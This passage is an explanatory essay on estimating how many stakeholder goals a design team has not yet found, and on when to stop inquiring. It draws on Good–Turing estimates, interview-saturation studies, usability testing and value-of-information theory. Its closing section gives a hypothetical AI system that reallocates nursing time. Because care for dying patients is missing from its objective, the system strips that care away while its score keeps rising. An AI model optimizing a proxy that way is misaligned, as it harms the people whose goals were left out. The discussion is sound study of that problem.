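To see why this works, suppose a team sets aside one of the 40 reports at random. Six of the reports contain the only mention of a goal, so the chance that the one set aside names a goal missing from the other 39 is exactly 6/40. The chance that a 41st report names a goal missing from the first 40 is almost the same. This argument relies on exchangeability and assumes nothing about how many goals exist or how common each one is. If the Chinese restaurant process is the right model, the two methods agree closely on average.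 With *a* = 2 and 20 reports, a team should expect 1.9 goals that are mentioned only once, which gives 9.5%, compared with 9% from the formula.

*Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces the estimate to a 1953 paper by I. J. Good, which reported his work with Alan Turing on code breaking at Bletchley Park. It also notes that the method is most useful for rare items and does worse than plain frequencies for common ones. This weakness is acceptable for designers, because they already know about the common goals.

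The 15% is a probability and doesn't show how many goals are missing. *Estimating the Number of Stable Configurations for the Generalized Thomson Problem* (2015) applies the method to a physics problem and describes it as estimating the combined probability of everything not yet seen. Five missing goals that would each be named by 3% of people add up to 15%, but so do 150 goals that would each be named by one person in a thousand. To estimate the number of missing goals, a team can use a formula from the statistician Anne Chao, which ecologists use for unseen species. It squares the number of goals heard once and divides by double the number heard twice. With six heard once and four heard twice, that gives 36/8, or 4.5, so at least four or five goals are probably still missing. The estimate is a minimum because very rare goals may not appear in either count.

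Estimates from small counts are also unreliable. If the team had heard four or eight goals exactly once, the estimate would have been 10% or 20% instead of 15%, and chance alone could easily produce that difference.

### What interview studies found

Abbie Griffin and John Hauser tested this kind of estimate on product design. Their 1991 working paper, *The Voice of the Customer* (journal version 1993), describes interviews with 30 potential customers of coolers, picnic baskets, bike bags and other things for carrying food. Seven analysts read the transcripts, and the researchers merged the analysts' findings into a list of 220 needs. Of these, 38 came up in only one interview, 43 in exactly two and 29 in exactly three. The most common need came up in 24 interviews.

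The researchers then asked how many needs they would have found with fewer customers. The answer depends on which customers come first, so they averaged over 70,000 random orderings. Twenty customers gave over 90% of the 220 needs.

But the 220 needs are only those that 30 customers mentioned. To estimate how many were missing, Griffin and Hauser assumed that each need has its own probability of coming up in an interview, and they fitted a curve to how those probabilities vary across needs. The fitted curve implies that the 30 customers had revealed 89.8% of all the needs, so the full list would contain about 245, including 25 that nobody had mentioned. When people name several goals each, the Good–Turing method estimates how many new goals to expect from the next person by dividing the number of goals that only one person named by the number of people interviewed. Here that is 38/30, or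 about 1.3. The fitted curve gives a similar figure, about 0.9, so by either estimate a 31st interview would probably have revealed a new need.

Griffin and Hauser hypothesize that finding 90–95% of customer needs takes 20 to 30 interviews. With the values they fitted to their data on coolers, their formula gives only 84% for 20 customers and 90% for 30. The upper end of the range seems to come partly from a second data set, on office equipment, where the same kind of model implied that nine interviews and eight focus groups had found 98% of the needs. Griffin and Hauser say that better interviewing or differences between the products might explain the higher figure.

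Unlike Cassel's approach, their model assumes that the number of needs is fixed, so "90% of the needs" has a definite meaning. In the Chinese restaurant and Indian buffet processes, the number of possible goals is unlimited, so a team can estimate how fast new ones are appearing but not what percentage it has found.

The cooler counts allow a rough test between the two views. Under the simple buffet process, the expected number of goals heard twice is half the number heard once, and the expected number heard three times is a third of the number heard once. With 38 needs heard once, that predicts 19 heard twice and about 13 heard three times, but Griffin and Hauser found 43 and 29. Rare needs were therefore scarcer, relative to the others, than the open-ended model predicts, and a list that nearly ends describes these customers better. I wouldn't read too much into this for AI systems, because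 a picnic cooler is a familiar object that mostly affects whoever carries it, and that isn't really true of a system that decides which patients a nurse sees first.

### Saturation

Social researchers have studied the same problem, which they call saturation. According to *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, the term goes back to a 1967 book by Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss, and now usually means the point at which new data add little or nothing relevant to the research question. For decades, researchers reported interviewing "until saturation" without explaining how they knew they had reached it.

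In *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) measured how many new themes appeared as they analyzed more interviews. They used 60 interviews with women at high risk of HIV, 30 in Ghana and 30 in Nigeria, about how women discuss sex and how honestly they answer researchers' questions. Analysts gave each theme a code and counted the new codes that each batch of six interviews required. The first six Ghanaian interviews produced 80 of that country's 109 codes (73%), and the next six brought the total to 100 (92%). The 30 Nigerian interviews added five more codes, only one of which was new in substance.

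"Twelve interviews" has since become a popular rule, but Guest and colleagues attached conditions to it. Their interviewees were similar, everyone answered the same questions in the same order, and the topic was narrow. They warned that twelve would probably not be enough for a varied group or a vague subject.

They also calculated their percentages as if the 30 Ghanaian interviews had revealed every code. Griffin and Hauser made the same kind of assumption before fitting their model. They found that 34 of the 36 most frequent codes had appeared within the first six interviews, and they equate a code's importance with the share of interviews in which it appears. This reassuring result is less informative than it looks, because frequent themes nearly always turn up early. A theme that half of all people mention has less than a 2% chance of being absent from six interviews. Among the least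 frequent codes, 62% had appeared after six interviews and 82% after twelve.

Designers may miss a very important goal because few people mention it. If 2% of patients would mention a particular harm, twelve interviews with randomly chosen patients have a 78% chance of missing it. Griffin and Hauser make a similar point about "exciting needs", which customers rarely voice because they don't think anybody could meet them. They cite the Japanese company Kao, which found a large market for a detergent so concentrated that it took up far less storage space. Once somebody points out such a need, most customers agree that it is important.

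Later studies give a spread of numbers:

- FHI 360's *Riddle me this* gives medians of eight interviews to reach 80% saturation and 16 to reach 90%, with ranges of 5 to 11 and 11 to 26.
- *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* reports that Hagaman and Wutich needed 20 to 40 interviews to saturate broad themes across research sites in different cultures.
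- The same review describes a study by Francis and colleagues that reached saturation at the 17th interview, for categories the researchers had chosen in advance.
- Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024), in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, say that researchers still do not agree on a minimum.

Francis and colleagues also proposed a test for saturation. Researchers analyse an initial sample, of perhaps ten interviews, and then look for a short run, perhaps three, that yields nothing new. A dry run of three is weak evidence, though. Under the buffet process with six goals per person, interviews 11 to 13 would add nothing about 22% of the time, and the 20 interviews after them would still add five or six goals on average. (Whether those goals would justify 20 more interviews depends on what is at stake.)

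Hearing a goal named is also different from understanding it, and estimates based on lists of goals cover only the first. *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation*, by Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi, treats the two as separate kinds of saturation. The chair team could write down "easier transfers" after its first interview with a nurse but need several more interviews to learn that the arm has to drop on the side nearest the bed.

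### When the respondents are too alike

Suppose that the 40 reports in the Good–Turing example came from 36 nurses and four porters, and that two of the nurses and all four porters each named one of the six once-only goals. The pooled estimate is still 15%, but the share of people who named a goal that nobody else did is 6% among nurses and 100% among porters. The team has nearly finished with the nurses and barely started with the porters. The pooled estimate is accurate for the next report only if the next person is drawn from the same mix of nine nurses to every porter.

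So a team should make a separate estimate for each kind of stakeholder, even though each will be less precise. Guest and colleagues recommend something similar for comparing groups, with perhaps twelve people from each. A new group made a small difference in their Nigerian data. Some of the women were students who did not describe themselves as sex workers, and the analysts had to create two extra codes for them late in the study, both variations on existing codes. Estimates for nurses and porters still don't cover the goals of the laundry contractor whom nobody thought to interview.

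Interviewers can break exchangeability too. Griffin and Hauser note that interviewers had learned to track the needs they had already heard and probe for new ones. This helps find goals but makes the counts harder to interpret. If an interviewer moves on whenever somebody brings up a familiar need, that need gets fewer repeat mentions, and the list will look less complete than it is. Referrals usually cause the opposite error. A nurse who recommends her friends will probably send the team to people with similar complaints, and the repeats will make the list look more complete than it is.

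As a check, designers can compare the order in which goals appeared with many random shuffles of the same reports, much as Griffin and Hauser did with their customers. If the last ten interviews produced far more new goals than the last ten usually do in the shuffles, the team has probably reached a new kind of person or learned to ask better questions. In either case, it shouldn't rely on an estimate that assumes nothing changed.

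### What counts as one goal?

All these methods count goals, so somebody has to decide when two people have named the same one. "My back hurts", "we lift patients too often" and "the old chair's arm drops down" could be three goals or one. If the team decides that four of its six once-only goals belong under headings it already has, the estimate falls from 15% to 5%, even though nobody has learned anything new.

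Guest and colleagues call this the "lumper-splitter problem" and mention researchers with more than 500 codes and others who extract four or five themes from a large data set. The second group, the lumpers, will reach saturation much sooner. Even in Guest and colleagues' own careful study, analysts revised code definitions 36 times, and most of the changes to a code's basic meaning made it broader. The code "religion" at first covered statements that faith obliges people to tell the truth. After the first Nigerian interviews, the analysts widened it to include religion as an obstacle to honesty. They could reasonably have created a new code instead, and then the Nigerian interviews would have added six codes rather than five.

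In *To saturate or not to saturate?*, Braun and Clarke reject attempts to say how many interviews are enough for this sort of analysis. Their objection has some merit if the number depends as much on the analyst as on the people interviewed. A design team can make the number less arbitrary by writing its rule for merging goals before it starts counting. For example, the rule could treat two complaints as the same goal if the same change to the chair would satisfy both. The team can also make the estimate twice, with coarse and fine categories. If the results are 5% and 15%, it should report both.

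The number of readers matters at least as much. In the cooler study, individual analysts found 54% of the needs on average, with a range from 45% to 68%. The professional expert in qualitative research was near the bottom of the range, and the engineering teams who would use the results were near the top. Griffin and Hauser suggest that experts may have preconceptions about what a customer need is. If so, a single reader could reach the point of finding almost no new needs while half of those people mentioned remained unnoticed in the transcripts. A second reader might find needs that the first would keep missing however many interviews were added.

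### Estimating the concentration parameter

In the 20-report example, *a* was given, but a real team has to infer it from the same reports it wants to extrapolate from. If the team has found eight different goals in 20 reports, its best estimate of *a* is about 4.4, which gives an 18% chance that the next report contains a new goal. Even if the Chinese restaurant process describes the hospital perfectly, eight goals would be an unremarkable result for any *a* from about 2.5 to 7.3, so the chance of a new goal could be anywhere from 11% to 27%.

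Cassel notes that discoveries from other projects can help with the present one, so a team might take its first estimate of *a* from earlier work. It should do so cautiously, because the value can differ widely between projects. By Griffin and Hauser's fitted values, an average need had a 16% chance of coming up with any one customer in the cooler study, but a 39% chance in any one interview or focus group about office equipment. A team that used the office equipment figure for coolers would have badly overestimated how much it had heard. Another hospital's chairs are probably a better guide to this hospital's chairs than either study is to the other, but the team would have to judge that similarity itself, because the formulas don't measure it.

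A better safeguard is to test the forecast. The team can fit the model to its first 20 reports, write down how many new goals it expects from the next ten, then collect those ten and compare the result with the forecast. One test will not prove much, since ten reports may contain no new goals by chance, but over several projects a team would learn whether its forecasts are usually too low.

### Estimates of what AI systems have not yet said

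Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied these estimates to language models in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*. They asked each model 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems, checked the answers against sources such as Wikipedia, and merged different names for the same theorem. They then used how often each theorem had come up to estimate how many more the model could name.

The estimated number of unnamed items was sometimes large enough to change the ranking. GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems, while the newer GPT-4o named only 702. But a larger share of GPT-4o's theorems were rare, which suggested that it could name more, and its estimated total was 1,189, compared with 1,064 for GPT-3.5. The length of a design team's list of goals can similarly mislead about how many goals there are.

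Li and colleagues' method is an extension of Good–Turing that forecasts what a whole further round of questions would reveal. In its raw form, if *t* is the size of the new round relative to the old one, and *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃ are the numbers of items seen once, twice and three times, then

expected new items = *t* × *n*₁ − *t*² × *n*₂ + *t*³ × *n*₃ − …

With Griffin and Hauser's counts, this method is useful for a small extrapolation but breaks down for a large one. For ten more customers, *t* is 1/3, and the first three terms are 12.7, −4.8 and 1.1, which add up to about nine new needs. The curve fitted to the same data gives about seven. For 90 more customers, *t* is 3, and the terms are 114, −387 and 783, so a small change in any of the counts would change the estimate greatly. Li and colleagues use a smoothed version that shrinks the later terms. When they hid part of their data and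 predicted it from the rest, the estimates were close for up to three times as many further queries as they had observed. Their published totals extrapolate to 100 times as many, far beyond the range of that test, so the estimate of 1,189 theorems deserves less trust than the method's shorter-range estimates.

The totals also depended on the prompt. Clearer instructions and requests for more theorems at a time increased both the number of theorems the models named and the estimated total. The estimates therefore partly measured what one prompt would eventually bring out, rather than everything a model knows. Interviews have the same problem. If the chair team asks only about comfort, its discovery rate will fall towards zero once people have nothing new to say about comfort, even if they have other goals the team hasn't found.

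A team could use this method to forecast how many more suggestions a model would make about who a hospital's AI system might affect and how. Like a count of simulated interviews, this forecast could not replace one based on real people. Li and colleagues could check theorems against a reference work, which made their counts credible, and they limited their method to items that are easy to verify and count. The team could not check the model's suggestions this way, because no reference work lists what the night staff want.

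## When should inquiry stop and action begin?

If six goals have each come up in only one of a design team's 40 reports, the next report has about a 15% chance of containing a new goal. Whether the team should hold another interview depends on how much a new goal would improve the design and what the interview costs. A 15% chance of learning that somebody would prefer a chair in green might not justify another interview, but the same chance of learning that the chair tips over when a patient leans on it would justify many.

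### The value of information

The value of information is how much better people can expect a decision to turn out if they learn something before making it. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out much of the mathematics in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). In 1966 Ronald Howard illustrated the idea by asking what a company should pay a clairvoyant to reveal an unknown, such as a competitor's bid.

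Suppose the chair team has to decide whether to add a drop-down arm, which would cost £20,000 for the whole order. If nurses slide patients across to the bed, the arm will prevent £50,000 worth of injuries. If they use a hoist, it will prevent none. The team thinks there is a 30% chance that nurses slide patients. Without asking, it expects the arm to lose £5,000 (0.3 × 50,000 − 20,000), so it leaves the arm out and gains nothing. If it asks first, it can add the arm only if nurses slide patients, for an expected gain of £9,000 (0.3 × 30,000). The answer is therefore worth £9,000 to the team. If the team were already 90% sure that nurses slide patients, it would add the arm without asking, and the answer would be worth only £2,000. It would be worth nothing if it could not change the design.

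In 1967 I. J. Good, who also published the Good–Turing estimate, proved that free information never lowers expected utility. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, set out the proof, which is short. If *p* stands for a possible answer and *a* for a possible act, then

Σ P(*p*) × max EU(*a* | *p*) ≥ max EU(*a*)

The left side is the expected utility of asking first and then choosing the best act given the answer. The right side is the expected utility of choosing an act now. For each answer, the act chosen knowing it is at least as good as the act chosen without it, so the average over all answers is at least as good too. Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that picks the best tax regime for each state separately, which will do at least as well as one that picks a single regime for the whole country.

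The theorem has four conditions:

- The information costs nothing in money, time or lost opportunities.
- Getting it does not affect anything that the success of the decision depends on.
- The person deciding maximises expected utility.
- The person updates beliefs by Bayes' rule.

Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem may still fail when observation is inexact. They imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. Someone who glances at it can narrow the hand's position down to three adjacent ones. If the hand is at 53, she can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she bets on "even" and loses. If the hand is at an even number, she bets on "odd" and loses. With bets that cost 60 cents and pay a dollar, she would do better not to look. The example depends on the disputed claim that she can have this evidence without knowing exactly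 what it is. If she knew, she could work out that the hand was at the middle position. Wheeler describes the older view that the evidence in such exceptions is never really free. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the theorem does not extend to people whose beliefs are too imprecise to express as single probabilities.

Designers are more likely to have trouble with the second condition. An interview about software that might replace ward clerks can frighten the clerks, and a trial chair can raise hopes that the final order disappoints. The proof is also hard to apply to undiscovered goals, because it averages over a list of possible answers, and a team can't list goals that nobody has thought of. The team can only include "some goal we haven't heard yet" as a possible answer, then estimate how likely that is and how much such goals tend to matter.

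Good's theorem implies that the team's only reasons to stop inquiring are the time and resources inquiry takes and the harm or disruption it causes.

### Cassel's equilibrium

Cassel's 2014 rule compares the improvement that new goals might bring with the cost of finding them. To estimate that cost, the team works out the cheapest set of activities that would reveal something new, given what it has already done. If an interview costs £500 and has a 10% chance of producing a new goal, the team should expect to spend around £5,000 per goal, and more as the chance falls. If it doesn't know how productive an activity is, it can run one as a trial. Cassel adds that the cheapest route to one particular kind of discovery may not be the best use of money. A night on the ward is unpredictable, but it might reveal goals, stakeholders and design options at once.

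On the value side, the team estimates what share of new discoveries would actually change the design and how large the improvement would be. Cassel calls the expected improvement from further activities the "gap". When he turns to measures for scoring a design process, he usually subtracts the cost of discovery, and that net figure is the discovery gap. He proposes several versions:

- The Preference Discovery Gap covers new stakeholders and the goals they bring.
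- The Alternative Discovery Gap covers designs better than the best one found so far.
- The Variable Discovery Gap covers design decisions that nobody has realised are open, such as whether the chair needs arms at all.
- The Challenge Discovery Gap covers conditions that would spoil a design that otherwise looks good, such as a ward floor that slopes.

The cost/risk equilibrium is ideally the point at which further discovery would bring less expected value than it costs. But Cassel notes that "we could always imagine some new aspect of the problem with very high impact." If goals are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them, a single new goal could overturn the evaluation of every design. He therefore assumes that each stakeholder has a margin of indifference, below which they would not notice a difference in value, so there is a smallest difference worth considering. He also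 assumes that there is a largest difference any choice could make by any criterion.

Assuming a largest difference ensures that the search ends. If nothing can be worth more than £2 million, the team can stop once the chance of a new goal times £2 million is less than £500. With a concentration parameter of 2, that takes 7,998 interviews. The bound shows that a stopping point exists, but to find a practical one, the team needs estimates of how valuable new goals usually are. Assuming a smallest difference matters less, since nobody would pay £500 for an improvement that no one could notice.

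### Thirty-eight interviews or 190

Suppose that each interview costs £500 and produces one report, that one new goal in four changes the design, and that each change is worth £40,000. A new goal is then worth £10,000 on average. Using the discovery rate *a*/(*a* + *n*) from the Chinese restaurant process, the team should stop after *n* interviews when

10,000 × *a*/(*a* + *n*) ≤ 500

which happens when the discovery rate reaches 5%, or *n* = 19*a*.

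| | *a* = 2 | *a* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews before stopping | 38 | 190 |
| Goals found by then, on average | 6.5 | 30.4 |
| Cost of the interviews | £19,000 | £95,000 |
| Interviews before stopping if one new goal in 100 also averts a £2 million loss | 118 | 590 |
| Interviews before stopping if delay adds £500 to the cost of each | 18 | 90 |

A 1% chance of averting a £2 million loss is worth £20,000, which triples the average value of a new goal. With *a* = 2, the team does 80 more interviews for £40,000 and expects to find about 2.2 more goals, worth £66,000. The chance that any of these goals averts the large loss is only about 2%, so nearly every team that follows the rule will finish its extra interviews without averting it, and its manager may well conclude that the interviews were a waste.

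The last row reflects what Cassel calls the Real Impact Rate, the rate at which people suffer harm while design continues. If the hospital's current chairs injure staff at a cost of £1,000 a day, and the team does two interviews a day, each interview really costs £1,000. A thorough search can therefore harm the people it consults.

The stopping point is proportional to *a*, which the team has to estimate. For the team that found eight goals in 20 reports, the best estimate of *a* gives a stopping point of 84 interviews at these prices, but the plausible range for *a* gives anywhere from 48 to 139. Stopping at 38 when *a* was really 10 would mean missing out on about £67,000 of net value, and continuing to 190 when *a* was really 2 would waste about £44,000. The team heading for 38 would probably notice its error, because it would have found about 16 goals by then instead of six or seven.

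### Looking one step ahead

This calculation considers only the next interview. That is enough because the team is assumed to know *a*, so the chance of a new goal falls after every interview, whatever the person says, while the average value of a goal and the cost of an interview stay the same. If the 39th interview isn't worth its cost, the 40th won't be either, and neither will any longer series of interviews. Statisticians call such a problem monotone.

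*Optimal and Adaptive Stopping in the Search for New Species* (Rasmussen and Starr, 1979) studies the same decision for biologists. A searcher gains something for each species found and pays a fixed cost for each observation, and each extra species is worth no more than the one before. A searcher who knew how common every species was should stop when the chance of seeing a new one, times its value, no longer exceeds the cost of an observation. Real searchers don't know this chance, so Rasmussen and Starr suggest using the Good–Turing estimate instead. Ferguson (1994) reports in *A Poisson Fishing Model* that this version compares well with the full-knowledge rule in numerical computations.

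A design team can apply this rule without knowing *a*. The team stops interviewing when the Good–Turing estimate is no greater than the cost of an interview divided by the value of a new goal. If an interview costs £500 and a new goal is worth £10,000, the threshold is 5%, so a team whose estimate is 15% should continue. Ferguson also suggests a Bayesian version, in which the searcher starts with a prior over how common the species are. Looking one step ahead is still the best policy in that version, and the interview calculation above is the limiting case in which the number of possible goals is infinite.

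Nicholas Gotelli, Anne Chao and colleagues used the species rule to decide when to stop searching for the ivory-billed woodpecker, which may be extinct. *When Should You Stop Looking for a Possibly-Extinct Species?* reports that they considered the reward for finding one so large, relative to the cost of an observation, that the threshold is close to zero. In effect, the search at a site continues until every species found there has been observed at least twice. For a hospital team worried about one very dangerous oversight, the equivalent would be to continue until every goal found has been reported at least twice.

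That is easy to check, but it can mislead. Starr (1979) showed that a family of such estimates is right on average, yet may be "strongly negatively correlated" with the true chance of finding something new in a given search. If a team happens to hear many rare goals once each, its estimate goes up. But those goals are now on the list, so the chance of hearing a new one has gone down, and the team may keep searching for too long. A team that happens to hear few rare goals can stop while many are still missing.

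Looking one step ahead is not enough when discoveries also change the team's estimate of what remains. Ferguson explains this with fishing. If an angler knows how many fish a lake held at the start, each success leaves fewer fish to catch. If the number of fish follows a Poisson distribution with a known average, the catch so far gives no information about how many remain, so the angler can choose a leaving time in advance. But if the average itself is uncertain, many early catches suggest a well-stocked lake. The expected number of remaining fish can then rise after a catch, and an angler who looks only one step ahead may go home too early. A design team that doesn't know *a* faces much the same problem.

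Kohn and Shavell (1974), writing about search in economics, point out that searching further also teaches the searcher about the distribution being searched. They think a model without this learning is a good approximation only if the searcher's prior beliefs are very strong compared with the new evidence. Suppose the chair team hasn't spoken to the night cleaners. It thinks there is a 95% chance that they have nothing new to add and a 5% chance that each of them has a 50% chance of naming a new goal. The first interview therefore has a 2.5% chance of producing a new goal, which makes the interview worth £250 on average, too little to justify holding it if the team looks only one step ahead. But a new goal would also show that the other cleaners were worth interviewing. If ten more interviews were then possible, each with a 50% chance of producing another goal, together they would be worth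 £45,000 after costs. With that included, the first interview is worth 0.025 × £55,000, or £1,375, and the team should hold it.

The shortcut can also fail if the most valuable discoveries tend to come late. A one-step rule suits oil exploration because companies generally find the largest deposits first, but the most important goals could emerge early or late. The 118-interview calculation assumes that a new goal has a 1% chance of averting the £2 million loss whenever it appears. If people mention dangerous problems only after they come to trust the interviewer, that chance would be lower at first and higher later, and the team might stop just before the most valuable discoveries.

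Finally, some activities are worth doing only as a group. If access to the night shift requires a £3,000 security clearance, one interview may not justify it even though ten would. The team should compare doing the whole group with stopping.

### How many people should test a computer system?

The interview figures are invented, but software designers have made a similar calculation with real data. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, used results from 11 studies of user interfaces. In five of them, researchers watched people use the system. In the other six, evaluators inspected it against accepted principles. Nielsen and Landauer found that a simple formula fitted the results well:

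problems found by *i* people = *N* × (1 − (1 − *L*)^*i*)

Here *N* is the total number of problems and *L* is the average chance that one person reveals a given problem. Across the studies, *N* averaged 41 and *L* averaged 31%. A manager can estimate both numbers early in a test. If one user reveals ten problems on average and a pair reveals 16, then *L* = 2 − 16/10 = 40% and *N* = 10/0.4 = 25, so a third user should reveal three or four more. Estimates from two or three people vary a lot, though. With four people, the standard deviation of the estimated total was 21% of the number of problems observed, and with six it was 9%.

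To find the best number of test users, Nielsen and Landauer assumed a fixed cost of $3,000 plus $1,000 per user, and doubled both for very large projects. They used earlier analyses to estimate the benefit of finding a problem.

| Project | Benefit per problem | Best number of users | Total cost | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $1,000 | 7 | $10,000 | about $38,000 |
| Medium-large | $15,000 | 15 | $18,000 | $613,000 |
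| Very large | $200,000 | 20 | $46,000 | $8.2 million |

In the medium-large project, the ratio of benefit to cost is highest at 3.2 users, but testing more is still worthwhile. Three users would give about $413,000 of benefit for $6,000, and the next 12 would add $200,000 for another $12,000. Stopping at about three makes more sense if the team is going to fix the design and test it again, because fixes often introduce new problems and exhaustively testing a version that is about to change has little value. Nielsen and Landauer suggest about three users per version, or nearly seven if each new version costs $20,000 to produce.

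Nielsen (2000) recommended testing three or four users per group for a system with two distinct user groups, and three per group for a system with more. The column's title, *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, became a popular rule of thumb, which other researchers soon challenged.

In *Testing Web Sites: Five Users Is Nowhere Near Enough* (2001), Jared Spool and Will Schroeder had 49 people carry out the same task on four working websites. The first five users revealed only 35% of the problems, whereas Nielsen and Landauer's averages predict 84%. The 35% result implies that each user had about an 8% chance of revealing a given problem. Using that figure in the medium-large calculation raises the best number of users from 15 to about 46.

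Nielsen and Landauer's own data include a similar case, in which 15 people used an office system that included a spreadsheet and a word processor. They revealed 145 problems, 76 of which only one user encountered. The fitted values were 12% and 166 problems, which would make 45 users the best number for a medium-large project. Because 12% is far below the average of 31%, a team that plans a test from the average should be ready to change its plan after the first few users.

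Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 users and drew random sets from them. Some sets of five found 99% of the problems, but others found only 55%. The worst set of ten found 80%, and the worst set of 20 found 95%. This challenge differs from Spool and Schroeder's because five users may do well on average and still leave an unlucky team with almost half the problems undiscovered. A company that runs hundreds of small tests can accept that variation, but a team that tests a safety-critical system only once probably shouldn't.

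These studies are decent evidence that designers can use rough numbers to decide when to stop, and that they need to check those numbers as results come in. The studies are weaker evidence about goals. A usability test shows where people struggle with tasks someone has chosen for them, so it may not show that the system should have been doing a different task.

The formula also assumes that the list of problems is fixed. Each new user finds, on average, 31% of the remaining problems, so the number left shrinks quickly. The benefit per problem, relative to the cost per user, is a hundred times higher for the very large project than for the small one, but the best number of users rises only from 7 to 20. In the interview example, where the list has no fixed end, the same increase would move the stopping point from 38 interviews to 3,998. When the stakes are high, whether the list of goals nearly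 runs out can matter more than any of the costs or benefits.

### Adding up the gaps

Cassel's final version of the equilibrium differs slightly from the rule used in these calculations. Because someone can always imagine a high-impact discovery, he considers possible gaps in value one size at a time. The team has reached equilibrium if, for "any particular magnitude", the gap multiplied by its likelihood is less than the cost of the activities that would close it.

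Suppose a night on the ward costs £400 and might reveal three goals, to do with noise, storage and cleaning. Each is worth £300 after weighting by likelihood. None of them justifies the night alone, so the team passes Cassel's test and stops. But the team should go, because one night could reveal all three goals, which are worth £900 together.

The same thing happens in the interview example. Ordinary design changes are worth £10,000 per new goal and averted disasters £20,000. With *a* = 2, a team that compares each value with the cost separately will stop after 78 interviews, when even averting disasters no longer justifies another. A team that adds the values together will continue to 118. The loss from stopping early is fairly small here, about £4,500, because there are only two sizes of gap. If the same £30,000 were spread evenly over 60 sizes, each would be worth only £500 per new goal,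 and the first team would stop after a single interview, though the stopping point shouldn't depend on how finely the possibilities are divided.

Cassel's test can make a team stop too early but never too late, because if one gap alone justifies an activity, the total does too. The team can correct this by adding up the value of everything an activity might reveal before comparing it with the cost. *Optimal strategies for discovering new species in continuous time* (Alsmeyer and Irle, 1989) considers species that may differ in value. As Ferguson describes its rule, the searcher multiplies the value of each unseen species by the rate at which it turns up, then adds up the results. Cassel comes close to this when he recommends judging an activity by everything it tends to reveal. He also states the equilibrium more simply, and better, in terms of total expected value.

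### Losses with no clear upper limit

Adding up the gaps brings back the problem that Cassel was trying to avoid. Suppose the next interview has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing a goal whose neglect would cost £1 million, a 1 in 20,000 chance of revealing one whose neglect would cost £2 million, a 1 in 40,000 chance for £4 million, and so on. Each possible loss adds £100 to the interview's expected value. If the largest possible loss is £8 million, the total is £400 and a £500 interview is not worth holding. If the largest is £32 million, the total is £600 and the interview is worth holding. If there is no largest loss, the total is infinite, and no price would be too high for another interview.

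The probabilities in this example have a fat tail, which means that extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get larger. If each doubling of the loss cut its probability by three-quarters instead of by half, the contributions would be £100, £50, £25 and so on, and the total could never exceed £200. Whether probabilities fall fast enough to offset rising damages is central to the economist Martin Weitzman's work on climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that fat tails arise where existing knowledge can't place narrow enough limits on the damage. His "dismal theorem" gives conditions under which the expected loss from very unlikely catastrophes is indefinitely large.

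Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agrees that the choice of probability distribution matters and that standard economic analysis breaks down under Weitzman's conditions. But he concludes that these conditions do not apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. Weitzman (2011) replied that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its mathematical form. Dethier thinks the two disagree less about the evidence or the theory than about which possibilities people should consider when making political decisions.

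Cassel settles the matter by assuming a largest possible difference. This seems fair for a hospital chair, where the worst outcomes are serious injuries, deaths and a product recall, and a team can put rough limits on how many there might be. For a superintelligence, the answer would depend almost entirely on the limit, and nobody has a good way of choosing it. The likelihoods are no easier to estimate. Cassel wrote in his 2012 essay that existential risks "provide no direct frequencies", so a team can't rely on counting past cases.

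A designer who faces a risk of unlimited loss should keep asking questions indefinitely only if another interview might reveal the catastrophic goal and nothing terrible could happen in the meantime. If delay also carries a risk of unlimited loss, the expected loss is infinite whether the designer acts or waits, so comparing expected values can't settle the question. The designer may do better to limit the damage the action could do, for instance by putting six chairs on one ward before ordering 600.

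## What makes action on an incomplete list of goals more or less harmful?

The harm an AI system with an incomplete objective does depends on how hard it pursues the goals on its list and on whether anyone can undo the result. Similarly, if a hospital buys bad chairs, six will hurt fewer people than 600 and will be easier to send back.

### Twelve hours of nursing time

Suppose an AI system divides 12 hours of nursing time a night among urgent treatment, routine checks and company for dying patients. For simplicity, suppose the value of each is the square root of the hours it receives, so each extra hour adds less value than the one before. The best division is four hours each, for a total value of √4 + √4 + √4 = 6.

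If nobody consults the chaplain, the system's objective omits company for the dying. The system can always raise its score by moving time from dying patients to the other two tasks. It ends up spending six hours on each of those tasks and none with dying patients, and the total value falls to √6 + √6, or about 4.9.

The omission does not do harm from the start, however. If the ward had been spending eight hours on company and only two on each of the other tasks, the system's first changes are improvements:

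| Hours for treatment / checks / company | System's score | True value (square roots) | True value (logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 2 / 8 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| 3 / 3 / 6 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 / 4 / 4 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 5 / 5 / 2 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| 5.5 / 5.5 / 1 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| 6 / 6 / 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 | falls without limit |

The score and the true value rise together until each task has four hours. After that, the score keeps rising while the true value falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once somebody makes it a target.

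The last column values each task at the natural logarithm of its hours. With square roots, omitting company lowers the ward's total by at most about a fifth of the best possible value. With logarithms, once little time for company is left, each further halving of it lowers the total by about 0.7, so the loss has no limit. Which version is more accurate depends on the goal. Square roots suit goals the ward can manage without, such as fresh flowers, while logarithms suit goals such as oxygen, since extra routine checks can't make up for running out of it.

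### When an omission is certain to be costly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this result. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and her utility *U* rises with each. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from rising together, and each has a minimum value. A machine receives an objective that covers only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to improve its score for as long as it can.

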